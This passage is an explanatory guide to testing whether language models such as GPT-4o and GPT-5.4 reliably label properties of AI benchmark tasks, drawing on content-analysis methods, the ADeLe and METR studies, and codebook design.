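# Language models as coders of task properties in AI evaluation: how to test whether their labels are reliable

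## What it means for a language model to code a task

An AI benchmark is a collection of tasks on which researchers test AI systems, usually reporting the share that each system solves. That share reveals little about which tasks a system will fail or why. Evaluation researchers therefore also describe each task by how much knowledge it requires, how unfamiliar it is, how easily a solver can check an answer, and how long a person would need. Because benchmarks can contain thousands of tasks, researchers increasingly use a language model to describe them. Social scientists have long done similar work by hand on newspapers, speeches and broadcasts. They call it content analysis and have strict standards for deciding when to trust the labels.

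A task property is a feature of the task itself, such as the reasoning it requires. A coder is a person or language model that labels tasks by following written rules. The codebook contains those rules, including definitions, levels, examples and instructions for doubtful cases. AI researchers often call it a rubric.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to code 16,108 benchmark questions, a collection they named ADeLe. One of the questions concerns a 58-year-old male patient. GPT-4o received the question together with the codebook entry for a single property, reasoned step by step, and finished with a whole number from 0 to 5. It gave the question a 3 for logical reasoning and a 2 for "volume", which stands for the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the task.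 (The volume scale is logarithmic, so each extra level multiplies the time.)

The two ratings require different knowledge. To rate reasoning, a coder has to judge what inferences the question demands and which level's description fits them best. To rate volume, a coder has to know something about people, because the text of a question rarely states how long a competent person takes to answer it. Other properties require neither kind of knowledge. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used a later model, GPT-5.4, to code software tasks. One property in its codebook is whether the AI system attempting the task has internet access, which a coder can read off the set-up. If the system answering the patient question gets only text and no browser, the label is 0. Some properties of this sort can be computed without a coder. According to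 *ADeLe v1.0*, the project page from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a program uses the number of answer options to compute how hard each ADeLe question is to guess.

GPT-5.4 returned every label in the same format, a number with a short explanation and a confidence score. But the label for internet access (0 or 1) deserves far more trust than the labels for the creativity a task requires (1 to 10) and the percentage of a lone expert's time that a team would need (1 to 100).

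### What researchers do with the labels

One use of such coding is to check whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on several other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so their scores could not separate a fairly good system from a very good one.

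Labels also help predict success on new tasks. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from 19 numbers per question, whether the model would answer correctly. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when they held out whole tasks, and 0.75 when they held out whole benchmarks. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's web summary of the work, gives a headline figure of about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is very likely the AUROC for those two models (0.88 and 0.87 in the 2025 paper), which is not a percentage of correct predictions.

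A language model's labels can predict how difficult questions are on some benchmarks but not others. *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features* (Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) used GPT-4's labels for properties such as negation, vocabulary and reasoning to predict how many language models would fail a question. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the labels accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance in difficulty. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, predictions based on the labels were slightly worse than predicting the average difficulty for every question.

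METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, summarises each system's performance using a single task property, the time humans take to complete the task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve for each system that relates this time to the system's chance of success. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's "time horizon".

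Explaining failures is more ambitious. In a toy example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four properties and faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure and attribute it to the second property, where the system has 2 and the task needs 4. At METR, Kwa, West and colleagues tried something similar with real tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they timed human experts on software tasks. In another version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they also scored many of the tasks on 16 properties and reported much lower AI performance on "messier", less structured tasks.

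The LessWrong post examined why AI systems do better on some tasks and worse on others than human completion times would predict. GPT-5.4 coded each task on about 25 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a solver can easily check its score and whether the task needs a novel idea. Almost none of the labels had a clear relationship with AI performance. Only the label for whether known approaches suffice reached significance in the expected direction, and it did so barely, on one of three measures.

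That null result is hard to interpret without evidence about the accuracy of the labels. Checkability and novelty may matter little within this set of tasks, or they may matter and GPT-5.4 may have mislabelled them. The author spot-checked some labels and found them reasonable, but admits that the checking was limited, partly because some definitions were vague and partly because the tasks were hard to understand in enough detail.

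### Coding a task and grading an answer

Language models also grade other AI systems' answers, a job easily confused with coding. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o for both. To code a question, GPT-4o received a codebook entry and the question. To grade a response, it received the question, one system's response and the correct answer, and rated the response from 1 (surely incorrect) to 5 (surely correct). A question's label for logical reasoning stays the same whichever system attempts it, but each system's response needs its own grade, so 15 systems need 15 grades per question.

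The larger difference between grading and coding is that graded questions have an answer key. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 grades by hand against the recorded answers and found 98% of them correct. They had no answer key for the coding because, as they write, "there is no ground truth in the levels". Evidence that a model grades answers accurately is therefore weak evidence that it codes tasks well. Coding is sometimes also called grading, which can confuse the two. The LessWrong author called GPT-5.4 a "task grader" in the prompt and then had to remind it that it was "grading the task (not solving it)".

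### What content analysis requires

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes a small content analysis in which five coders read newspaper articles about a political race and rated how each one portrayed the challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). The 40 articles were a random sample of those published about the race by the largest newspaper in the incumbent's district in the week before the election. After training, the coders worked separately.

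Each part of this design has a counterpart in task coding. The unit of analysis, which receives the label, is a task instead of an article. The codebook is the same kind of document. Reliability data are the labels that several coders independently give to the same sample of units. Researchers use the agreement in that sample to judge how far they can rely on labels for the full set. Reliability is the degree to which tasks keep the same labels when the coder, the occasion or the wording changes.

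The method does not require coders to be human. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, devised alpha, a widely used measure of agreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011) lists "measuring instruments" alongside observers, judges and annotators among the sources whose agreement alpha can measure.

In a guide for users of coding software, Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three kinds of evidence about reliability:

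- Stability is a coder's agreement with itself when it codes the same tasks again.
- Replicability is agreement between coders who work independently from the same codebook. Hayes and Krippendorff call it reproducibility.
- Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard.

Krippendorff ranks stability as the weakest evidence and accuracy as the strongest. A coder who misreads a definition the same way every time is perfectly stable. Comparing independent coders can expose that misreading, because others may well read the definition differently, and it also reveals inconsistency within each coder. Comparing their labels with a trusted standard exposes even the mistakes that all the coders share.

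Measuring the accuracy of labels would settle most arguments about them, but researchers can seldom do it. Krippendorff points out that trusted standards are rare, and that where one exists, coding is unnecessary except to test a small sample. Whether a standard is available depends on the property. For internet access, the standard is the configuration of the task's environment. For expert time, researchers can compare a model's estimate with the recorded times from Kwa and colleagues, but only for some tasks. The lengths of the roughly 230 tasks in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) come partly from observed human times and partly from estimates. Even an observed time depends on whom the researchers accepted as an expert, as the LessWrong author points out.

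No instrument measures how much reasoning a task demands. Moros-Daval and colleagues describe levels of such demand as "a convention rather than absolute measures". Researchers usually compare the model's labels with human reference labels, but those can be wrong too. This is why Hayes and Krippendorff consider replicability the strongest kind of reliability that is feasible to test, and why most of the work of validating a model coder goes into testing it.

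### Reliable labels can still be wrong

Validity is the degree to which labels measure the property they are meant to measure. Agreement between coders does not guarantee it. If a codebook defined the reasoning a task demands by the task's word count, coders who counted correctly would agree perfectly, but their labels would measure length. A difficult two-line riddle would get the lowest level.

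Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a less clear-cut case in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. In the question, a 68-year-old woman whose breast cancer has spread to the bone wants help with back pain, and the solver must choose the most appropriate osteopathic technique from ten options. The human coders, by consensus, and GPT-4o both rated the question's demand for applied-science knowledge at 5, the top level. By the codebook's rule of thumb, roughly one person in 10,000 can solve a level 5 question. GPT-4o then answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that either both ratings were wrong or something outside their list of properties affected the result.

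One correct answer to a level 5 question is weak evidence that its label is wrong, because a guess has a one in ten chance of being right and strong models do solve some level 5 questions. But even perfect agreement between the humans and the model doesn't show whether the question deserved its 5, since both may have rated it 5 because of its technical vocabulary.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that predictive power further supports a codebook. This evidence is useful, but it does not show that each label captures the property it is named after. When they had GPT-4o rate only how difficult each question seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that rating predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for the full set of labels. A general impression of difficulty can therefore predict a good part of what the detailed labels predict. A label for logical reasoning could help a classifier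 because it reflects overall difficulty, even if it contains little information about logic in particular.

### What changes when the coder is a model

The practical advantage of using a language model as a coder is that it can label many questions without tiring. The human coders in the study by Zhou and colleagues usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to code 50 questions on one property. Some could not explain a few of their own ratings afterwards, possibly because they were tired, according to the researchers. At that pace, one person would need about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce the 289,944 labels that GPT-4o supplied. A model's earlier labels do not affect its later ones, at least when each question goes into a fresh prompt.

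Researchers can also easily rerun a model to test whether its labels are stable, and they should not assume that they are. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues presented model coding as an opportunity for "stable and fully-reproducible annotations" and set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. In their 2026 supplement, they note that many language models are not deterministic even at that setting.

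Several runs of one model should not be treated as several coders, even though reruns are cheap. Krippendorff requires coders to work independently, and warns that choosing them from among close acquaintances produces deceptively high agreement. Two runs of GPT-4o share all of their training, so they are likely to misread the codebook in the same ways, and their agreement is evidence of stability only. Krippendorff's warning about thorough but undocumented training also applies, because users mostly cannot inspect the enormous amount of training a model has had, whereas a researcher can write down a human coder's preparation, which might take an afternoon.

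Using different models is closer to using different coders. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison by repeating the coding with DeepSeek-V3 and with a small Llama model. The more errors the models share, the less independent their labels are.

Finally, a model's owner can withdraw it. Zhou and colleagues used one dated version of GPT-4o, gpt-4o-0513, and once OpenAI stops serving that version, outsiders can no longer repeat the coding with the same model. Human coders also leave projects, and content analysis allows for this by requiring that coders be replaceable, meaning that someone else with similar qualifications and the same codebook should produce much the same labels. A codebook that works with only one version of one model fails that requirement, even if its labels were stable while the model was available.

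## Writing the codebook and finding where it is ambiguous

A good test of a codebook is whether people who had no part in writing it can apply it and get the same labels. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook that sorts statements about European Council summits into credit-claiming, credit-sharing, blame-shifting and plain description. After several rounds of training and revision, the original team reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but independent coders working from the published text reached only about 0.43. Tai and Li suspect that the team learned some distinctions through training and discussion but never wrote them into the codebook. Like the independent coders, a language model has only the written codebook to work from.

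Researchers usually define the property, write rules for what counts, add examples, and try out the codebook. They then read the disagreements, revise the codebook, and freeze its text before coding tasks that were not used in the revision.

### Definitions, rules and anchor examples

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of definition. The loosest is the bare name of the concept ("Is this a protest?"), and a dictionary entry is somewhat more precise. Most social science needs a stipulative definition, which a researcher writes for a particular study. The paper compares four published codebooks for protest events. The codebook for ACLED, a conflict dataset, requires at least three participants and excludes violence by the protesters. The Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook sets no minimum size and includes violent protests. A report of angry youths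 smashing shop windows can therefore be correctly coded as a protest under the Consortium's codebook but not under ACLED's.

"Novel" and "easy to check" are at least as ambiguous as "protest". A researcher who wants to know whether easy checking helps AI systems has to decide who does the checking, at what point in the work, and with what resources. Human coders used to prompt researchers to make such decisions by asking questions, such as whether a labour strike counts as a protest. A language model usually returns a plausible label without asking, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure". They distinguish errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying a complete one, and a better model can reduce only the second kind.

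The next step is to write down what the property includes and excludes. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, propose a format that both people and models can read, with a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what counts and what does not, and positive and negative examples. Their entry for "riot", adapted from a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, covers violent clashes between sizeable groups but generally excludes clashes with state forces. A mob that beats up police officers during a raid on a gambling den counts as a "violent political demonstration" instead. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses a similar format with a separate list of tricky cases.

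Anchor examples are tasks whose labels the codebook fixes in advance, ideally at least one for every level of a scale. Without them, coders have to guess how much counts as "significant". For instance, the LessWrong codebook for METR's tasks described only levels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 of its ten-point creativity scale and gave no example tasks. Two careful coders could easily differ by two points on such a scale.

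The most informative anchor examples are close to a category's boundary. The codebook for tutoring transcripts in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has separate fields for near-hits and near-misses, alongside ordinary examples and non-examples.

Models can also follow a codebook's examples over its definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, attached every definition in three political codebooks to a different label. For each text to be coded, they then showed the model 8 to 20 similar texts that human coders had already labelled. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The small model Mistral-7B scored about 0.02 against the new scheme when the examples kept their old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when the examples followed the new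 scheme too. A few fixed anchors probably influence the model less than examples chosen afresh for each text, but anyone who revises a definition should still recheck the label of every anchor.

### Piloting and reading the disagreements

In a pilot, two or more coders independently label a small batch of tasks, and the researcher reads the ones on which they differ. A disagreement does not in itself show that the codebook is at fault. Tai and Li compare a model's labels with human reference labels and sort the mismatches by cause:

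- The codebook clearly supports the reference label, so the model made a mistake.
- The codebook clearly supports the model, or similar cases have different reference labels, so the reference labels need checking.
- The wording is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and the researcher can repair it without changing the concept.
- The codebook could settle the case only with a new criterion that the concept does not supply.

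They revise the codebook only for the third cause. They read five to ten cases of each common error pattern and rewrite an entry only if the same faulty clause explains most of them. The last cause matters a great deal for task properties. Deciding whether a new combination of two old techniques is "novel" means deciding what the study measures, and a researcher should not treat that as a wording fix.

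Tai and Li tried this on the summit codebook and the one for violence in Pakistan. In both cases, the revisions reduced the errors they targeted on documents not used in the diagnosis. Some revisions also helped a second model, while others had effects specific to one model. Wording that works for one model may therefore need to be piloted again with another.

With thousands of tasks, the researcher needs a way of finding the ambiguous ones. He and colleagues had six language models code 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions, using an early codebook, and looked for the utterances on which the models disagreed most. Their measure of disagreement is

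D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where p is the share of models choosing a given label, n is the number of models, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they all choose different labels. For a yes-or-no property and six models, the largest possible value is about 0.39, from a three-three split, so a cut-off suited to many categories would miss every dispute over a binary label.

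He and colleagues then tried several ways of using the disputed cases. In the best one, experts labeled the cases and explained their reasons, and a language model then rewrote the codebook. Models using this codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook the experts had revised over six months. Two automatic methods that used no expert labels did worse than the original codebook. Disagreement between models can show where a rule is unclear, but someone who knows the purpose of the study still has to decide what the rule should be. Checking for disagreement also won't reveal an ambiguity that all the models resolve in the same way.

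Training cannot fully replace this stage. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 students code evaluative language in TED talks after training and practice in class, but had no time for repeated rounds of discussing disagreements. The students did not reach high agreement. The lack of these discussions may be one reason, but the categories were also subjective and the students were not native English speakers.

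### Why the final test needs fresh tasks

Suppose two coders disagree on 10 of 50 pilot tasks, and the researcher writes a rule to settle each dispute. When the coders label the same 50 tasks again, they may agree on all of them, and they may also remember how the disputes were settled. But if each rule fits only the task that prompted it, they will still disagree on about a fifth of new tasks. Agreement on the pilot tasks therefore overstates how well the codebook will work on the rest of the benchmark.

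The researcher freezes the codebook, including its anchors and, for a model, the whole prompt, before measuring reliability. The test uses tasks that nobody used to write or revise the codebook. It also has to exclude the anchors, because the codebook contains their labels. Tai and Li diagnosed the Pakistan codebook on 573 documents and tested the revisions on another 1,045, and they did not use the test results to change the wording further. If a researcher revises the codebook after looking at the test disagreements, those tasks become pilot tasks and the next test needs new ones. Tasks labeled with earlier versions of the codebook also need to be relabeled with the final one.

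Halterman and Keith suggest that two experts who apply the frozen codebook separately, with no other communication, should agree almost perfectly. They intend this standard for concepts where a complete codebook implies one right label per document. Properties such as creativity may never meet it, but the test still shows how far short they fall.

### GPT-5.4 as a coder of METR's tasks

The LessWrong study describes a long codebook that its author wrote and tried on a small subset of tasks, but it reports no second coder. The tasks came from two METR collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. In the version that Kwa and colleagues used, HCAST had 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench had seven eight-hour tasks in machine-learning research.

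GPT-5.4 worked inside each task's environment with the same tools as an AI system attempting the task, so it could open files, run commands and read any scoring code provided. It scored the 25 or so factors and recorded what made it unsure of each score. The prompt also included a question about which definitions were ambiguous. Adding this question to any pilot takes little effort, although the answers may omit ambiguities that the model resolved without noticing them.

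The author used each AI system's time-horizon curve to predict its success rate on a task from the time humans need. The author then tested whether the factors were related to the gap between the predicted and actual rates, averaged over two Anthropic systems (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). Before the full analysis, the author registered three factors as the most promising. Even their effects were small and uncertain, and one was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

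The author's possible reasons for the mostly null result include the vague definitions, limited spot checks, narrow range of tasks and crude yes-or-no labels. GPT-5.4 also had no reference solutions, which might have clarified how much new thinking a task required. Random labelling errors tend to hide real relationships, so the null result is weak evidence against the factors that were hardest to code.

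The factors differ a lot in how ambiguous they are. `exact_score_tool` is 1 if the solver has a tool or script that it can run easily and without limit to see its exact score. It is 0 if the solver must work out the score itself, or if the tool computes the score without showing it. Running the tool settles nearly every case, including disagreements between coders.

`close_to_training_distribution` is 1 if the task probably belongs "in the same reference class" as tasks on which a leading AI model was trained. The entry does not specify which model or how broad a reference class is, and a coder generally cannot inspect the training data. The entry's examples of familiar work include standard coding, debugging and machine-learning engineering, which on a generous reading would cover much of HCAST and RE-Bench. A coder who reads the entry that way will give most tasks a 1, while one who looks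 for closely matching tasks will give far fewer 1s.

`no_novel_ideation` is 1 if the solver can succeed with ideas that are already on the internet or in the files provided, and 0 if the task requires "genuinely novel ideas". It is unclear what counts as an idea here, because nearly every program combines published techniques and is also new in some detail. A neighbouring factor, `only_known_approaches`, is 0 if the task requires combining known approaches in a way that is hard to discover. The entry for `no_novel_ideation` has no rule on combinations, so a coder may or may not apply the one from `only_known_approaches`.

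### Rewriting a vague definition

A tighter version of `no_novel_ideation` could go under the name "published methods suffice" and read as follows:

- **Definition:** A public source, or a file supplied with the task, describes a method for every main step of the reference solution.
- **Procedure:** List up to five main steps and name a source for each. Label the task 1 if every step has a source and 0 if any step lacks one after a 15-minute search.
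- **Include:** Changes of parameters, file format or programming language still count as 1. So do combinations of methods that a source or the task's instructions suggest.
- **Exclude:** A combination that no source or instruction suggests counts as 0, even if each method is well known.
- **Doubtful cases:** If there is no reference solution, record "cannot tell".
- **Anchors:** Converting data files by a script, after working out the conversion rules from examples, is a 1. Finding an algorithm faster than any published one is a 0.

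Two coders who disagree can now compare their lists and find the step or source they disagree about. The first anchor is a real METR task, but the entry is only a draft and would need a pilot like any other. One likely problem is that a reference solution is only one way to succeed, so a task with an original reference solution may also have a routine one. Another is that a source may be too obscure for any solver to find in practice. The new entry measures how well documented one solution is, which is close to novelty but not the same.

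### METR's messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues had people label HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors that tend to make real work harder than benchmark tasks, such as a changing environment, a limited resource, or no provided way to check the answer. A task's "messiness score" is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. On HCAST, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict.

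Two internal contractors and one researcher supplied the labels. The parts of the paper that define the factors and describe the labelling don't report an agreement figure or whether more than one person coded each task. The total score is related to AI performance, which suggests that it captures something real, but this does not show that a second team would assign the same factors. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the factors partly because these seemed hard for current models, which could exaggerate the relationship.

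Some of the definitions are very detailed, but that does not always make them easier to apply. For "irreversible mistake availability", the coder imagines a person at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field. The factor is present if that person has a greater than 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of their working time that permanently lowers the score they could achieve. The thresholds are exact, but the coder has no data to compare with them. By contrast, a coder can often tell whether a task provides a way to check the answer by looking at the materials supplied with it.

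### Errors in composite properties

Several factors in the LessWrong study are composites, meaning that a task has the factor only if it has all of several simpler ones. One composite covers tasks that a solver can complete by steady improvement with known methods. It requires that the solver can estimate its score with little effort, that it is unlikely to have to abandon a half-working solution, that the score reflects small gains, and that known approaches suffice.

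Suppose a coder detects each of these factors 90% of the time when it is present, and its errors on the four are independent. For a task that truly has all four, the chance of detecting the composite is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

The coder would miss about a third of the tasks that have the composite property, even though its labels for each factor look reliable. To detect the property 90% of the time, it would have to detect each factor about 97% of the time.

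Errors are often not independent. The coder detects the composite up to 90% of the time if it misses all four factors on the same confusing tasks, but only 60% of the time if it never misses two factors on the same task. Researchers should therefore measure the reliability of the composite directly, as well as that of its parts. They should also have a program calculate the composite from its parts, because the model could make another mistake if asked to fill it in.

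A property that needs only one of several factors has the opposite weakness. If a task has none of four factors and the coder wrongly reports each one 10% of the time, it will wrongly report the property about 34% of the time. Adding up the factors, as in METR's messiness score, has one advantage, which is that missing a single factor lowers the total by one point instead of causing the coder to miss the property entirely.

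### Whether models follow the written definition

The wording of a codebook matters only if the model uses it. Halterman and Keith tested this in *Codebook LLMs* with small open-weight models, mainly Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. In one test, they added a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a remark about elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the rule and the remark are present. They tried each document with both additions, with only one, and with neither, and the models rarely got all four cases right.

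Halterman and Keith replaced informative labels such as "riot" with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the labels among the definitions. Performance fell both times, which suggests that the models relied partly on the ordinary meaning of the label. In one case, Mistral-7B chose a welfare category for a sentence supporting spending on education, although the codebook explicitly excluded education. With the codebook stripped down to labels and definitions, Mistral-7B's F1 was 0.20, and it rose to 0.29 when they removed the definitions too. The full codebook raised F1 to 0.53, so the written guidance as a whole did help.

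Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* that definitions can improve accuracy, especially in specialised fields, but that models do not use them consistently. When Mishra and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, with reassigned definitions, it followed the new definitions for about a quarter of the news reports in two datasets and for none of the sentences from party manifestos. It kept to the original scheme for 45 to 57% of the texts. Further training on human-labelled texts raised two smaller models' accuracy under the original codebook, but clearly improved their adherence to reassigned definitions in only one of six cases. A model can therefore agree closely with human labels while making little use of the codebook.

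These models are far weaker than the ones researchers now use to code tasks, so the failure rates probably do not carry over. Swapping labels is also an odd request, since no real codebook defines "riot" as something else. The exclusion rule is closer to what a real codebook contains. Both checks are easy to repeat on any new model. A researcher could rename `no_novel_ideation` to "factor 15", leave the definition alone, and recode a sample. If many of the assigned labels change, the name was influencing them. Names like "creativity" and "novelty" are especially risky because they have strong everyday meanings that may differ from the definition.

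### Repeatable rules and broader concepts

The rules that are easiest to apply consistently are often too narrow for the question. In the LessWrong codebook, for example, the factor `exact_score_tool` covers only tasks where the solver has a tool or script that reveals its score. `cheaply_check_exact_score` also covers tasks where the solver can reproduce the scoring itself. `cheaply_check_reasonable_proxy` covers tasks where the solver can build a decent substitute, for instance by setting aside some data to test its solution on.

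If the hypothesis is that AI systems do better when they can tell how well they are doing, the third factor fits best, because a system that can write a good test in two minutes is hardly worse off than one that receives a test. But to apply that factor, a coder has to judge whether a substitute that does not yet exist would be good enough. The first factor avoids this judgement but gives a 0 to many tasks that are easy to check. Near-perfect agreement between coders on the first factor would not be evidence that it measures the kind of checkability the hypothesis is about.

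More rules can narrow the gap, up to a point. Halterman and Keith note that extra clarifications and examples define a concept more exactly but lengthen the prompt, and models are known to handle long prompts less well. The LessWrong prompt defined 29 factors at once, including the composites, whereas GPT-4o coded the ADeLe questions one property at a time. Coding one property at a time takes more model calls but allows fuller rules and anchors. Splitting a broad property into several mechanical ones makes each label easier to repeat, although the errors accumulate again if the analysis requires all of those properties together.

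If the budget allows, it makes sense to code a sample of tasks with both a mechanical version and a broad one, and read the cases where the labels differ. If the solver could easily write its own test in nearly all of those cases, the researcher can add that case to the mechanical rule and try the revised rule on a new sample. If no one can describe a pattern in the differences, the researcher should keep the mechanical label's narrow name and not treat it as a measure of the broader property.

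## Choosing the human coders and what the model must match

Once the codebook is frozen, people have to apply it to a sample of tasks to provide human labels for comparison with the model's. The researcher must choose these coders, decide how many tasks they will code, and set in advance how closely the model must match them. ADeLe, the collection of questions that GPT-4o coded, is a useful example because its creators documented most of these choices.

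### The human check of ADeLe

ADeLe's codebook has 18 scales, each from 0 to 5. Eleven cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality and volume, which can make a task harder without demanding more ability. Every scale has a general description, and each level has its own description and three anchor tasks. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study.

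Zhou and colleagues randomly drew 50 questions for each scale, 900 in total, with at least three at every level. Five of the paper's authors did the coding, three per question. They first rated the questions separately and then held a consensus meeting based on the Delphi method, a procedure for combining expert judgements. In its classic form, the experts respond anonymously over several rounds. If the highest and lowest ratings of a question were two or more levels apart, the coders discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise they used the majority rating, which always existed because three ratings that span at most one level must include two that are identical.

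The table gives the agreement among the three people before the meeting, and the agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o.

| Scale | Among the people | Consensus and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Verbal comprehension | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Verbal expression | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Identifying relevant information | 0.79 | 0.84 |
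| Critical thinking | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Applied sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Formal sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 |
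| Social sciences and humanities | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Atypicality | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Volume | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| **Average** | **0.83** | **0.86** |

The figures are r_WG values, which compare the spread of the ratings with the spread that random rating would produce. Researchers usually treat 0.7 as good agreement, although coders who use only part of a scale can easily reach it.

Zhou and colleagues describe the 0.86 as a Spearman correlation in one passage of the 2025 preprint and as r_WG in two others. The *Nature* article describes it as r_WG throughout, so that is the correct description. The distinction matters because a Spearman correlation compares only the order of the ratings. If GPT-4o had rated every question one level above the consensus, the correlation would have been 1, but r_WG would have been lower.

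The average of 0.83 measures agreement among individuals, while 0.86 measures GPT-4o's agreement with a consensus, so the two averages don't show that GPT-4o codes slightly better than a person. Combining several people's ratings cancels out some of their mistakes, so a competent coder will usually agree more with a consensus than with another individual. Suppose that three people and a model each label a yes-or-no property correctly 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree on 68% of the tasks. The majority of the three people will be right on about 90% of the tasks, so the model will agree with the majority on about 74%. The model will look better than the people even though it is equally accurate. A fair comparison has to measure the model and an individual person against the same other people.

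Models with similar averages can also differ widely on individual scales. In the supplement by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.83 against the same consensus, slightly below GPT-4o. But it scored higher than GPT-4o on applied sciences (0.88 versus 0.75) and lower on formal sciences (0.67 versus 0.81). A researcher who needs only one or two properties should choose a model by its scores on those properties.

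### Who should do the coding

At the consensus meetings, the ADeLe coders found several reasons for their disagreements. Some coders, mainly those whose main language is not English, had misread words or technical terms. Some questions were beyond the coders' expertise. Cultural differences affected the ratings, especially on some of the knowledge scales, and tiredness may also have contributed.

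Discussion can fix a misread word, but it helps much less when the coders all lack the relevant knowledge. Three people who don't understand a question about contract law can only agree on a guess. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend using experts whenever possible and, failing that, highly trained crowd-workers. How much expertise a coder needs depends on the property. Any careful person can check whether a task provides internet access, but judging the reasoning in a graduate physics problem probably takes a physicist. Experts may misjudge levels on scales like ADeLe's, which depend on how many people could solve the task, because someone who has worked in a field for years can easily forget how few people know its basics.

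Calderon and colleagues also accept researchers as coders if they have experience with the task. But researchers may apply distinctions they never wrote down, as the team behind the European summits codebook probably did. All five ADeLe coders co-wrote the paper, so agreement among outsiders might well be lower than 0.83. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus is some evidence that the written rubrics convey most of the intended meaning. But Zhou and colleagues had refined the rubrics in trials with both human and AI coders, so the wording may already have suited models. It is safer to have at least some coders who join after the codebook is frozen.

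Two coders are enough to measure agreement. A third can show which of two conflicting labels is the unusual one, which is one reason Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three. On a fixed budget, adding coders means covering fewer tasks, since 150 labels can cover 50 tasks with three coders or 75 with two. Rotating the coders, as Zhou and colleagues did, spreads the work and makes the results depend less on any one person. But each person then codes fewer tasks (30 of the 50 on each scale, if the five coders shared them equally), which makes it harder to notice that one coder is reading a level differently from the rest.

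The human coders should first work alone, without seeing the model's labels, and the researcher should keep their original ratings. Only those ratings can show how reliable the codebook is, because agreement after a discussion may also reflect who argued best. The consensus labels are still useful as a reference, because discussion removes many careless mistakes.

### How many tasks to code

Krippendorff takes the required sample size from a formula by Bloch and Kraemer. For two coders it is

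N = 2z² × [ (1 + α)(3 − α) / (4(1 − α) × p(1 − p)) − α ]

where α is the lowest acceptable value of Krippendorff's alpha, p is the share of tasks with a given label, and z depends on the accepted risk of trusting unreliable labels. For a risk of 5%, z is about 1.645.

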